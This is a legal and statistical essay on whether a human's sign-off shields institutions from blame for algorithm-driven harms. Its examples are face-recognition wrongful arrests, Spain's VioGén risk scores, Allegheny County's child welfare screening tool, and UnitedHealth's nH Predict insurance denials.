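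As a general rule, an officer is not liable for an arrest if a magistrate independently finds probable cause. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Supreme Court treated a magistrate's approval as the clearest sign that officers had acted reasonably. The rule gives police a good reason to ask a neutral person before they arrest anyone.

There are two main exceptions. *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) concerned a Rhode Island trooper who obtained arrest warrants on thin evidence from intercepted phone calls. The Supreme Court held that a warrant does not protect an officer if a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the request failed to show probable cause. It also rejected the argument that the judge's decision automatically breaks the causal chain between the request and the arrest, because the statute behind such suits makes people responsible for the natural consequences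 of their actions.

The other exception covers officers who mislead the magistrate, deliberately or through reckless disregard for the truth. It comes from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a criminal case, but courts also apply it in civil suits. The court removes the false statements from the request, adds any important facts the officer left out, and decides whether the corrected version would still show probable cause. If it would, the deception made no legal difference. This resembles the but-for test, except that the court considers whether the corrected evidence would have been sufficient, not what the particular magistrate would have done.

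The exceptions matter because magistrates rarely refuse warrants. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, studied more than 33,000 reviews in Utah's electronic warrant system. Judges eventually approved 98% of the requests. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten approvals took a minute or less.

The approval rate, like any agreement rate, is ambiguous because police may send judges mostly sound requests. The review times are more revealing. A judge can notice a weak argument in three minutes but cannot discover a fact that the officer left out.

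### "Investigatory tools"

According to Uniting Now, Kilmer said in his request that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect and did not mention the software. The phrase is accurate, but it could also describe a fingerprint database or phone records. A judge reading the request would not have known that the identification came from a computer comparing two faces.

U.S. District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe the warrant would not have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he arrived at Osorio's name.

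Osorio needs both findings, the first about the evidence and the second about the warrant, to get past the general rule. If a face match alone were probable cause, a fuller request would also have succeeded, and the omission would not matter. If Kilmer had described the match fully and a judge had approved the warrant anyway, Osorio would have had to argue under *Malley* that no competent officer could have thought the evidence sufficient.

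Hart and Honoré's idea of a free, deliberate and informed act leads to a similar result. The judge signed freely but was not informed about the source of the identification, and that identification was the only thing connecting Osorio to the crime. The detective, who now benefits from the signature, was the person best placed to tell the judge.

The warrant request for Woodruff left out the tattoo, but that omission was less serious because the request also relied on a victim who had picked her photo. Osorio alleges that Kilmer left out the basis for the whole identification, and no witness in his case picked him out.

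The two cases had also reached different stages. Judge Levy ruled on Woodruff's case after both sides had gathered evidence. Meredith was deciding a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Kilmer may still be able to show that he compared the faces carefully, had other evidence, or carelessly left out any mention of the software. The ruling means that Osorio's account, if proved, could make Kilmer liable.

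Kilmer could also cite the forgery indictment as a human decision. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky, normally treats an indictment as proof of probable cause. But it held in *King v. Harwood* (2017), another Kentucky case, that a plaintiff can rebut this presumption if an officer helped start the prosecution by making knowingly or recklessly false statements. A grand jury that hears only the detective's conclusion is in much the same position as the judge who signed the warrant.

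### Qualified immunity

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. Usually the plaintiff must cite earlier decisions with facts similar enough that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. An officer can therefore violate someone's rights and owe no damages if no court had already ruled on a similar case.

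This is a serious obstacle in cases about new technology. Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, and Levy had seen the same lack of earlier rulings in Woodruff's case.

Meredith denied Kilmer immunity at this stage. According to Uniting Now, he considered the mistake obvious and compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. He reasoned that the Fourth Amendment does not let police hand the decision about probable cause to a computer program. On this view, because police have long needed evidence for an arrest, an officer does not need a precedent about each new machine to know that its unexplained answer is not enough.

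Comparing a face search to the toy is harsh, because the search is much better than chance at finding people who look like the suspect, and its results can be very useful to a detective who checks them. But the request gave the judge no way to tell how good this match was, so the software's general accuracy could not have informed the decision to sign.

Kilmer can raise immunity again after the evidence has been gathered, and officers can immediately appeal a denial of immunity on questions of law. Other judges do not have to follow Meredith's ruling, but a Sixth Circuit decision that agreed with him would give police in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee the kind of warning that Levy found missing.

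### Lipps v. Fargo

Police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She spent about six months in jail and is suing for $10 million.

A detective reportedly compared the suspect with Lipps's driver's license photo and social media pictures and thought her face, build and hair matched. This was a real human check, but it tested for resemblance, just as the software did. Lipps's bank records provided independent evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time, and they helped to clear her.

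Lipps's extradition from Tennessee involved more officials but added no check on the match. Under *Michigan v. Doran* (1978), once a court in the state seeking extradition has found probable cause, a court in the state where the person was arrested cannot reconsider it. The second court can consider whether the papers are in order, whether the prisoner is the person named in them, and whether that person is a fugitive. Lipps was named in the papers because of the mistaken match, so confirming her identity could not reveal the error. She could have argued that she was not a fugitive because she had never been in North Dakota, but that is hard to prove quickly from a distant jail. Osorio, whom police arrested in Florida on a Kentucky warrant, was in a similar position.

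North Dakota police have admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on AI tools used by a "partner agency". They conceded more than the Detroit officer's lawyers did, but they also shifted part of the blame to another police force. When one agency runs the search and another requests the warrant, each can describe the other's work as the decisive human step. The first can say it supplied only a lead, and the second can say it trusted a colleague's identification.

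The most important factual question in the suit is how much independent corroboration the police had before they obtained the warrant, which remains unclear. If they had only the detective's visual comparison, Lipps's case is close to Osorio's, although the result may depend on what the police told the judge about the match in the warrant request. In November 2026 ID Tech listed the case against the city among the pending suits over face matches.

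### Robert Dillon's suit in Florida

Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, sued in June 2026 over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that a face recognition algorithm wrongly flagged him and that police let an "error-prone" system "stand in for an investigation".

That description may be too simple, because witnesses reportedly picked Dillon from a photo lineup after the match. The police can argue that they investigated and that people, not software, identified him. His lawyers can answer that the match contaminated the lineup, as in Detroit. Even so, a court may find the officers' belief in his guilt more reasonable because witnesses picked him.

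The original complaint named the city, two individuals and the sheriffs of Jacksonville and Pinellas County. The Pinellas sheriff's office has long run a face recognition system that other Florida agencies use. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) drops the Pinellas sheriff and keeps the other defendants. Dillon is also asking for a permanent injunction governing the defendants' future conduct. The allegations remain unproved.

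Dillon is suing the Jacksonville sheriff in his official capacity, which in law is a suit against the office, so he must show more than a mistake by one employee. Another wrongful arrest might help him. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes the arrest of a 38-year-old man, called Nick in the article, after a botched investigation by the same sheriff's officers. The arrest cost Nick $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. But two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and an arrest before Dillon's would be better evidence than a later one that the office already knew of the problem when police arrested him.

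### An arrest without a warrant

In Britain, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a face search linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Police in England can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion without a warrant from a magistrate, so no judge reviewed the match before the arrest.

Thames Valley Police used the human sign-off defense when it attributed the arrest to the officers' own visual assessment, made after the match. The officers may well have looked at the pictures and sincerely agreed with the software, but their assessment, like the detective's comparison in Lipps's case, was not independent of the search. An American officer in the same position would at least have had to give written reasons if the arrest required a warrant.

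### Who benefits from the lead-only rule

Osorio's complaint alleges that Florence's police policy treated a face match as a lead that could not establish identity by itself. Such a policy would make it hard for Kilmer, a detective in that department, to argue that a reasonable officer would have considered a match sufficient. It would also make it harder to believe that the software was too minor a detail to mention to the judge.

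A policy violation alone does not win the case. In *Davis v. Scherer* (1984), the Supreme Court held that officials do not lose qualified immunity merely because they broke an administrative rule. Police policies may also include wording meant to limit their use in court. Under a template face recognition policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (KLC, 2025), a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Such wording cannot cancel a person's constitutional rights, but it suggests the rule is not meant to give the person arrested a separate claim for damages.

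The same rule can protect the department. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), an American city is not liable in a federal civil rights suit merely because its employee violated someone's rights. The plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A city with a written lead-only rule can reply that its policy forbade what the officer did. A clearer rule strengthens the case against the detective and makes it easier for the city to attribute the arrest to one person's misconduct.

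The plaintiff's best answer is that the department did not follow its written rule in practice. If supervisors routinely approved requests based on a match alone, or the city never taught detectives what counts as corroboration, the city may be liable for that custom or lack of training. Proving this takes records from many cases, which a person wrongly arrested once will not have at the start of a lawsuit. Such a plaintiff would need evidence like Detroit's audit of several years of arrests.

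Software companies can make the same argument as cities. In the Ohio murder case against Tolbert, a judge held that a match from the face search company Clearview was not probable cause. Clearview agrees, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. The company can therefore support the court's criticism of the police without accepting any fault in its product, since by its account the officers treated a lead as proof. Courts would have to decide in suits against the makers whether such warnings protect a vendor from liability.

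The city cites its policy, the company cites its warning, and the detective cites the judge and the lack of precedent. If all these defenses succeed, the person arrested recovers nothing, even though everyone agrees that the match was not enough for an arrest. *Osorio* makes the detective's defense harder to use when the judge did not know about the match. Cities often pay settlements on behalf of their officers, so the city may still pay for a ruling against the detective.

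Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring police to tell the judge about a face search. Detroit already does this under its settlement, and a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. Disclosure would make the judge's review a better check, because the judge could ask what other evidence there was. It would also strengthen the officer's defense. A detective who described the match honestly and still got the warrant signed could say, with more justification than Kilmer, that an informed judge had made the decision.

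## Domestic violence scores in Spain and child welfare scores in Pennsylvania

In the wrongful-arrest cases, software directed police toward the wrong person. A risk score can also do harm by directing attention away from someone in danger, and the only human decision may then be to leave the score unchanged. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a tool to help choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Staff in both places can disagree with the score. There is evidence that Allegheny staff did so when the score was wrong, which makes the county the best case for the human sign-off defense.

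### How VioGén assigns protection

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 and uses it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports a current or former partner, an officer fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and any children. The form introduced in 2019 has 35 indicators, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms. The software weights the answers, adds them up and compares the total with fixed cutoffs. In an earlier version, a total of up to 9.4 meant "unappreciated" or negligible risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and anything above that extreme.

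The designers set those cutoffs with three aims: to miss few women at the lowest level, to place most of the gravest cases above medium, and to keep the number of women at each level in proportion to the protection police could provide. The last aim concerns budgets rather than danger. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by the system's developers, attributes over- and underestimates in such tools to the choices of the people who build them. By the developers' own account, then, when an officer accepts a wrong "low", the choices of those who built the tool also contributed to the error.

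Each level requires certain police measures, and officers may add others. Higher levels generally include the measures of the levels below them. The table gives examples from the current rules, the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which abolished the negligible level.

| Level | Examples of protection | Routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
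| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent, random surveillance of the man's movements | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection | Within 72 hours |

The VioGén software assigns a risk level automatically, and that level takes effect unless an officer changes it, whereas a judge who reads a risk score still has to decide the sentence.

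Under the 2019 version, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain, an officer could raise the risk level but not lower it. The developers' book suggests a reason. Rating a woman's risk too high does not necessarily restrict the accused man's rights, whereas a high rate of missed cases at the low levels would be unacceptable. The rule stops a careless officer from removing protection that the score would have given, but a woman whose score is too low still depends on the officer noticing the error.

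### The killing of Lobna Hemid

On January 11, 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their apartment near Madrid. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* reports that she told police he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered VioGén's 35 questions, the system rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. She went home without further protection. Her husband was released the next day after a night in jail. Hemid obtained a restraining order, but friends and relatives said he largely ignored it and moved into an apartment less than 500 meters away. Seven weeks after the beating, he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

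The officer could have raised the level, so the police cannot say that the software forced the result. But the officer had little information besides the answers on the form. Hemid was tired and wanted to finish the interview. Her neighbors had heard her screams but said that nobody interviewed them. Nobody interviewed the staff at her children's school either, though they had seen signs of trouble. More inquiries might have changed the answers, and therefore the score, or given the officer a reason to override it.

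Police have not released the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which answers produced the low score or what the officer thought of it. Occasional patrols might not have saved her. Some evidence suggests that the score kept affecting how people treated her case. Her brother-in-law said he had asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

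In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her. According to The New York Times, VioGén rated her risk as negligible, and a judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Her family won a verdict against the state in 2020.

Del Pozo Pérez (2023), a legal scholar, describes a September 2020 ruling against the Interior Ministry that appears to concern the same case. In her account, the algorithm gave a low rating, and the officers reduced it to "unappreciated" without further inquiries. If so, the judge who cited the VioGén score was relying on a rating that officers had chosen but that looked like the software's output. The current ban on lowering a level would have prevented that reduction, though a low rating would have brought little more protection.

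### What the 95% figure leaves out

Officials told The New York Times that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time. Eticas' audit and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* give the same figure, and both trace it to a 2014 study. The figure may still be roughly right, but the study predates the 2019 form and the homicide scale the ministry added to it.

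Eticas takes the VioGén acceptance rate as a sign that officers are handing their judgment over to the system. They may be, but an agreement rate does not measure influence. The VioGén rate also misses some disagreement. Because officers cannot lower a risk level, the records count an officer who thinks a score is too high as accepting it. If officers would choose a higher level in 5% of cases and a lower one in 15%, they would disagree with the software in 20% of cases, but the acceptance rate would still be 95%.

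The other problem is that the officer also supplies the answers. An officer who believes a woman is in serious danger may mark a doubtful indicator as present, which raises the score without an override. The 2025 rules let officers complete the form as often as necessary before the file goes to court, for up to 72 hours. New answers may reflect new evidence or an officer's wish for a different result. Either way, the final score may match the officer's view because the officer shaped it.

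Both problems mean the 95% figure could overstate how far officers defer to VioGén. But it could also hide deference, if officers who would have seen the danger themselves stop looking once they see a low score.

### Fifty-five of 98 homicides

The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment, and found that 55 had been scored as negligible or low risk. When the newspaper published its investigation, 83% of the system's 92,000 active cases were at those two levels. If the scores were unrelated to the danger of homicide, about 81 of the 98 women would be expected to have scores that low, so the figure of 55 doesn't show that the tool is wrong more often than not.

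Women at medium risk or above made up 17% of active cases but 44% of the women killed. By that comparison, homicide was nearly four times as common per case at those levels as at the lower ones. The true ratio could be larger or smaller. The higher levels bring more protection, which may have prevented some killings and made the scores look less accurate than they were. The homicide reports also cover 2010 to 2022, while the 83% of cases below medium risk comes from a later snapshot that includes women whose level had fallen since they first went to the police. In 2015, by contrast, 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, according to Eticas' figures.

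The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also says that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. By its figures, about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were later killed. The main VioGén score estimates the risk of any new violence, including psychological abuse and breaches of a court order, rather than the risk of homicide specifically. The low levels are not very safe by that measure, since about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk reported being harmed again.

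Base rates matter just as much for newer claims. Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the current rules because three of the last four women killed in the region had low ratings. If about 83% of women are at the bottom level, three out of four is close to what we would expect by chance, and four deaths are too few to judge accuracy with much confidence.

None of these figures is about the officers. Even if all 55 scores were avoidable mistakes, the total would not show how many officers had information that should have led them to raise the level.

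### Did VioGén reduce violence?

According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of gender violence cases to about 15% since 2007. The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women. The fall is large enough to take seriously, and patrols and regular contact plausibly prevent some attacks.

The comparison is only between earlier and later years, however. Spain passed a major law on gender violence in 2004, and changes in policing, the courts or women's willingness to report could all have affected the rate. If more women reported less severe abuse, the share attacked again could fall even if police protection had not improved. Eticas cites research that describes a control group as impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. The Basque Country has not used VioGén, but its police have their own risk scale, so comparing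 regions would only compare one tool with another.

If VioGén prevented attacks, it did so partly by changing whom the police protected. That would make it hard for the ministry to argue that the scores had no effect in the cases that ended badly. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The New York Times, complains that people credit the system for its successes but blame its failures on humans who did not monitor it properly.

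### What changed in 2025

The ministry replaced the software with VioGén-2 in October 2024. New rules for using it took effect on July 1, 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. The rules clearly state the sign-off defense. An officer supervises the assessment and makes the final decision, which may agree or disagree with the system, based on the available information and the officer's knowledge and experience.

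Officers can change the automatic risk rating only by raising it. They may do so after seeing it if they know of signs of danger that the form's indicators do not cover. The clauses that allow this do not require a supervisor's approval or a written reason. Officers also have discretion to close a low-risk case that has no court order in force, if they have contacted the woman, reassessed the risk and concluded that the conditions for another attack are absent.

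The ministry abolished the negligible level partly because some women with that rating had gone on to suffer serious attacks. In 2021, 45% of active cases were at that level, and an officer who raised one of them to low was overriding the software. The software now rates such cases low from the start, so the acceptance rate could rise even if officers behave exactly as before.

Under another change, a woman with a low rating who obtains a restraining order must be reassessed within 15 days of the first assessment. This makes her safety less dependent on what an officer learned in a single evening, and it would have mattered in a case like Hemid's if the rule had applied then.

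### Allegheny County's wrong scores

When someone phones the Allegheny County child welfare hotline, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the screener has seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses one statistical model to estimate the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from the home, and another to estimate the chance of a further report about the child. It turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the highest one for any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

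The county's human services department has used the sign-off defense for this tool. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that the department says decisions are not in any way "dictated" by the score, and that it expects few unintended harms because staff are willing to use their discretion.

A technical fault allowed researchers to test that claim. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a family with a long record as though it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with those staff saw. Most were the same or close, but some differed widely. The researchers excluded calls the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because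 screeners had no choice in those cases. That left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the tool was introduced.

| Type of call | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screener saw the mandatory label | 66% |
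| Screener saw the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Screener saw 11–15, correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Screener saw 11–15, correct score was the same or lower | About 30% |

Screeners investigated families with wrongly low scores about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the last two rows would be equal. Families that should have had the mandatory label were as likely to be investigated as families that had it, even when their displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Social workers' later findings support the screeners' choices. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families with wrongly low scores and for 15% of the others.

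Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They were more likely to reject these scores only in the top range, and they still investigated 57% of the calls mistakenly labeled mandatory. Before the tool, they had investigated about 45% of all calls and 58% of those that would have received the label, so the rate for the rest must have been below 45%. The comparison is rough because the mislabeled calls were probably riskier on average than the rest, but it suggests that the mistaken label led staff to investigate some families they otherwise would not have.

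### Not dictated, but influenced

The county is right that the tool did not dictate decisions, since staff declined to investigate about a third of the calls with a mandatory label. But after the tool was introduced, staff investigated more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%. Among calls whose correct score called for the label, the rate rose by 13 percentage points. If nothing else changed and the tool did not stop any investigations in this group, about 18% of the group's investigations would not have happened without it.

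But after the tool arrived, staff investigated calls in that group at much the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the fault had hidden the label. If the displayed score made no difference to these calls, it is not clear why the rate rose when the tool was introduced. Staff may have learned from the tool what to look for in a family's record, and kept looking for it even when the score was wrong. Or families with hidden labels may have had such worrying records that staff would have investigated them anyway. The study cannot separate these explanations because the wrong scores were not assigned at random.

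Later research on the same call screeners is more mixed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarizes a study which found that following the tool alone would have produced racially biased decisions, and that staff reduced the bias by overriding it. In another study, the screeners had been told very little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. They made a game of trying to figure it out. Staff can evidently correct a tool they don't understand, but distrust may also lead them to reject accurate scores.

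### Why staff caught the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the underlying records was a key reason for the good results. The fault corrupted the data used for the score but not the records that screeners could open themselves. A screener who saw a low score could also see the family's earlier contacts with the county and had heard the caller's account. A Spanish officer is less able to check a score because the answers on the form and the officer's own impression usually come from the same interview. A woman called Luz told The New York Times that she repeatedly received low ratings because fear and shame kept her from telling police everything. Her rating rose to extreme after she got help from a specialist lawyer. An officer who had heard only her first account had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

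Reviewers can use the records only if they have time to read them. The Allegheny screeners had time to inspect the data, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. A police union says that in some parts of Spain, one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic ratings when the pandemic increased their workload. Raising a risk level also creates work, because the police must then provide more protection. An officer in an overworked unit therefore has a reason to leave a low score unchanged, even though the rules require no paperwork for changing it.

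The Allegheny staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that we don't know whether screeners hired later would catch as many errors. VioGén has been in use since 2007, so many Spanish officers have probably never assessed a case without it. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on the system, says it can help a young, inexperienced officer recognize danger. That is a benefit, but such an officer is also the least likely to notice when the score is wrong.

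Allegheny staff rejected mandatory labels even though this required a supervisor's approval, but the requirement may have discouraged some of them. They corrected low scores, which needed no approval, more reliably than high ones. The requirement may explain the difference, but so may a belief that missing an abused child is worse than an unnecessary investigation. For Spain, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* recommends that officers attach a written justification to the score. If they had to write one every time, agreeing with the software would take as much effort as overriding it. Clear instructions on when to intervene would also help. The auditors warn, in a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms from AI, that without such instructions women may receive different ratings depending on who handles their case.

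Blame can discourage overrides even where the rules allow them. In Spain, an officer who accepts a low score can blame the software if the woman is attacked, much as Kentucky judges could blame the state's advice. Fear of blame should otherwise make officers cautious, since it is hard to prove that raising a level was a mistake. Susana Pavlou, co-author of a European Union report that covers VioGén, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. But the state lost in the 2020 ruling even though its officers had made the decision, and the ministry gains little by blaming the police or the software for the other's mistake because it is responsible for both.

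In Allegheny, a supervisor who approves a screener's rejection of a mandatory label shares responsibility for that decision, which may make screeners more willing to ask for approval. The study did not measure how staff thought about blame.

### How far the Allegheny result reaches

In the Allegheny study, staff overrode the score more often when it was wrong. This is better evidence for the defense than an override rate, and a county that can show it has a good reply to the charge that its reviewers approve scores automatically.

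However, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong only when it differed from what the tool would have shown without the fault. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, for example because the family's records are misleading or the danger is new. Screeners who catch a missing record by looking it up may have no way to catch that sort of error. Some mismatches also arose because information about a family changed between the call and the recalculation, so the tool could not always have shown the "correct" score at the time.

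Correcting individual scores apparently did not lead staff to discover the fault, since the researchers suggest that staff might have detected it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. They add that this display could instead have made detection less likely, if screeners had trusted the summary and stopped opening the full records.

For VioGén, the closest equivalent would be a study of cases in which the form omitted something the police already had on file, such as an earlier complaint against the same man. If officers raised the level more often in those cases, the ministry would have evidence like Allegheny's. Agudo's proposal that people state their decision before they see the software's recommendation would allow a more general test. If officers recorded a level at the end of the interview, before VioGén displayed its own, the ministry could count how often they changed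 their minds and in which direction.

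## UnitedHealth, Cigna and the doctors who sign insurance denials

American health insurers generally need a clinician's approval before they refuse to pay for care on medical grounds. Patients are suing UnitedHealth and Cigna, claiming that software made these decisions and doctors only signed them. UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. Cigna's tool, PxDx, checks whether the procedure and diagnosis codes on a bill match.

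Neither company gains much by blaming the doctors, because they work for it. The doctor's signature matters because UnitedHealth promises in its insurance documents that clinicians will make the decision, and some laws require it.

### How a prediction can end a stay

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. The company naviHealth has reviewed stays in skilled nursing facilities for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

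nH Predict compares a new patient with past ones. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, puts its database at about six million patients. Besides the length of stay, it estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home the patient will need, and the risk of a return to the hospital.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed with sworn statements from naviHealth managers, describes what happens next. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the prediction to help set a date for reviewing the stay. By that date the coordinator collects records from the facility, then either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor, whom naviHealth calls a medical director. Coordinators cannot deny care.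 The medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria, chiefly whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, only such a facility can provide. The criteria do not include how long similar patients stayed.

On this account, the prediction can affect a denial even if the doctor never sees it. Suppose two patients are in the same condition on day 14, and nH Predict estimates that one will leave on day 15 and the other on day 25. The first patient's coordinator sends the file to a doctor, who ends coverage on day 16. Nobody reviews the second patient until day 23. The doctor may have applied the criteria correctly to the first patient, but without the prediction, nobody would have reviewed that patient's coverage that week. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment and that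 Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. If so, the prediction would have less effect, but it might still have some.

### UnitedHealth's defense

UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a guide that helps families and facilities plan care. A company spokesperson said in 2023 that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations", according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). In a later statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and are "only made by medical directors – not by AI".

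The company has some good evidence for this. naviHealth employs about 122 medical directors, who train for eight to twelve weeks and review each patient's clinical information. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents showing that their pay does not depend on how many requests they deny. A patient may also be wrong about the tool's role. One plaintiff, Frank Perry, alleged that the insurer refused to authorize inpatient rehabilitation, but UnitedHealth says its records show it approved the request and that it does not use nH Predict for that type of facility.

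But the sworn evidence is narrower than the lawyers' argument. The lawyers wrote that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny prior authorization, which is approval before a patient enters a facility, and cited a statement by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations. In the cited paragraph, Druga says that the staff who screened these requests ran an nH Predict report when they referred a case to a medical director, from 2019 until naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023. She doesn't say there whether the doctors read the reports or what the reports were for. Elsewhere she says, in the present tense, that naviHealth "does not use" the tool to deny care, but the lawsuit covers denials since November 2019.

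The change in May 2023 offers a possible test of whether the doctors ignored the reports. If they did, their denial rate should have stayed about the same when the reports stopped, provided that the patients and the rules also stayed the same. New federal rules took effect in January 2024, so the best comparison would use the months before then.

### Targets for staying close to the prediction

Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, cites reporting by the health news site STAT on internal naviHealth documents. The documents set a 2023 target for coordinators to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected. Coordinators who missed the target risked discipline.

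For a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1% margin is about four hours. If the target applies to a coordinator's whole caseload, 20 such patients have a predicted total of 340 days, which the coordinator may exceed by 3.4 days. One patient who stays four extra days puts the coordinator over the target unless another patient leaves early. The software doesn't stop the coordinator from approving those four days, but the coordinator is penalized for approving them and not for referring the patient to a doctor who may end the stay.

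The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it evaluates coordinators on their adherence to nH Predict and disciplines or fires those who depart from it (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026, *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*). UnitedHealth denies this, and also argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant to the case because coordinators cannot deny care.

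That argument leaves out the coordinators' influence on which cases reach a doctor, when they arrive and what records come with them. If the allegations are true, the medical director resembles the isolated official in *Staub*, because the doctor signs but only the coordinators have a target to meet. UnitedHealth could truthfully say that nobody pressures its doctors to follow the algorithm even if the algorithm determined many of the outcomes.

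A target also makes the agreement rate useless as evidence of accuracy. If staff work to make stays match the predictions, the predictions will look correct even when patients leave too early.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Coordinators can shorten a stay without harming anyone by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment sooner, and a predicted discharge date helps them plan this. Congress also expected private plans to control costs. A loose target might encourage good planning, but a 1% target is harder to defend on these grounds because it assumes the tool can predict a patient's recovery almost exactly.

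### Denial rates and the "90% error rate"

In October 2024 the U.S. Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a staff report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. According to Riebel and colleagues, the report shows that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022.

UnitedHealth denied 87 of every 1,000 requests in 2019 and 227 in 2022, a much larger change than Kentucky's bail advice produced. If nH Predict caused the whole increase, 140 of the 227 denials (62%) would not have happened without it, and a court could conclude that any one of the 227 was probably due to the tool.

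The rise in the denial rate after naviHealth took over is good evidence that the new system as a whole led to more denials, but weak evidence that nH Predict's predictions did. UnitedHealth got new reviewers and procedures along with the software, and the pandemic began a few months later. The Senate report also discusses other tools, including one that approves requests automatically. The rate covers several kinds of care, while UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities. The rate also covers requests for prior authorization, whereas most of the named patients lost coverage partway through a stay.

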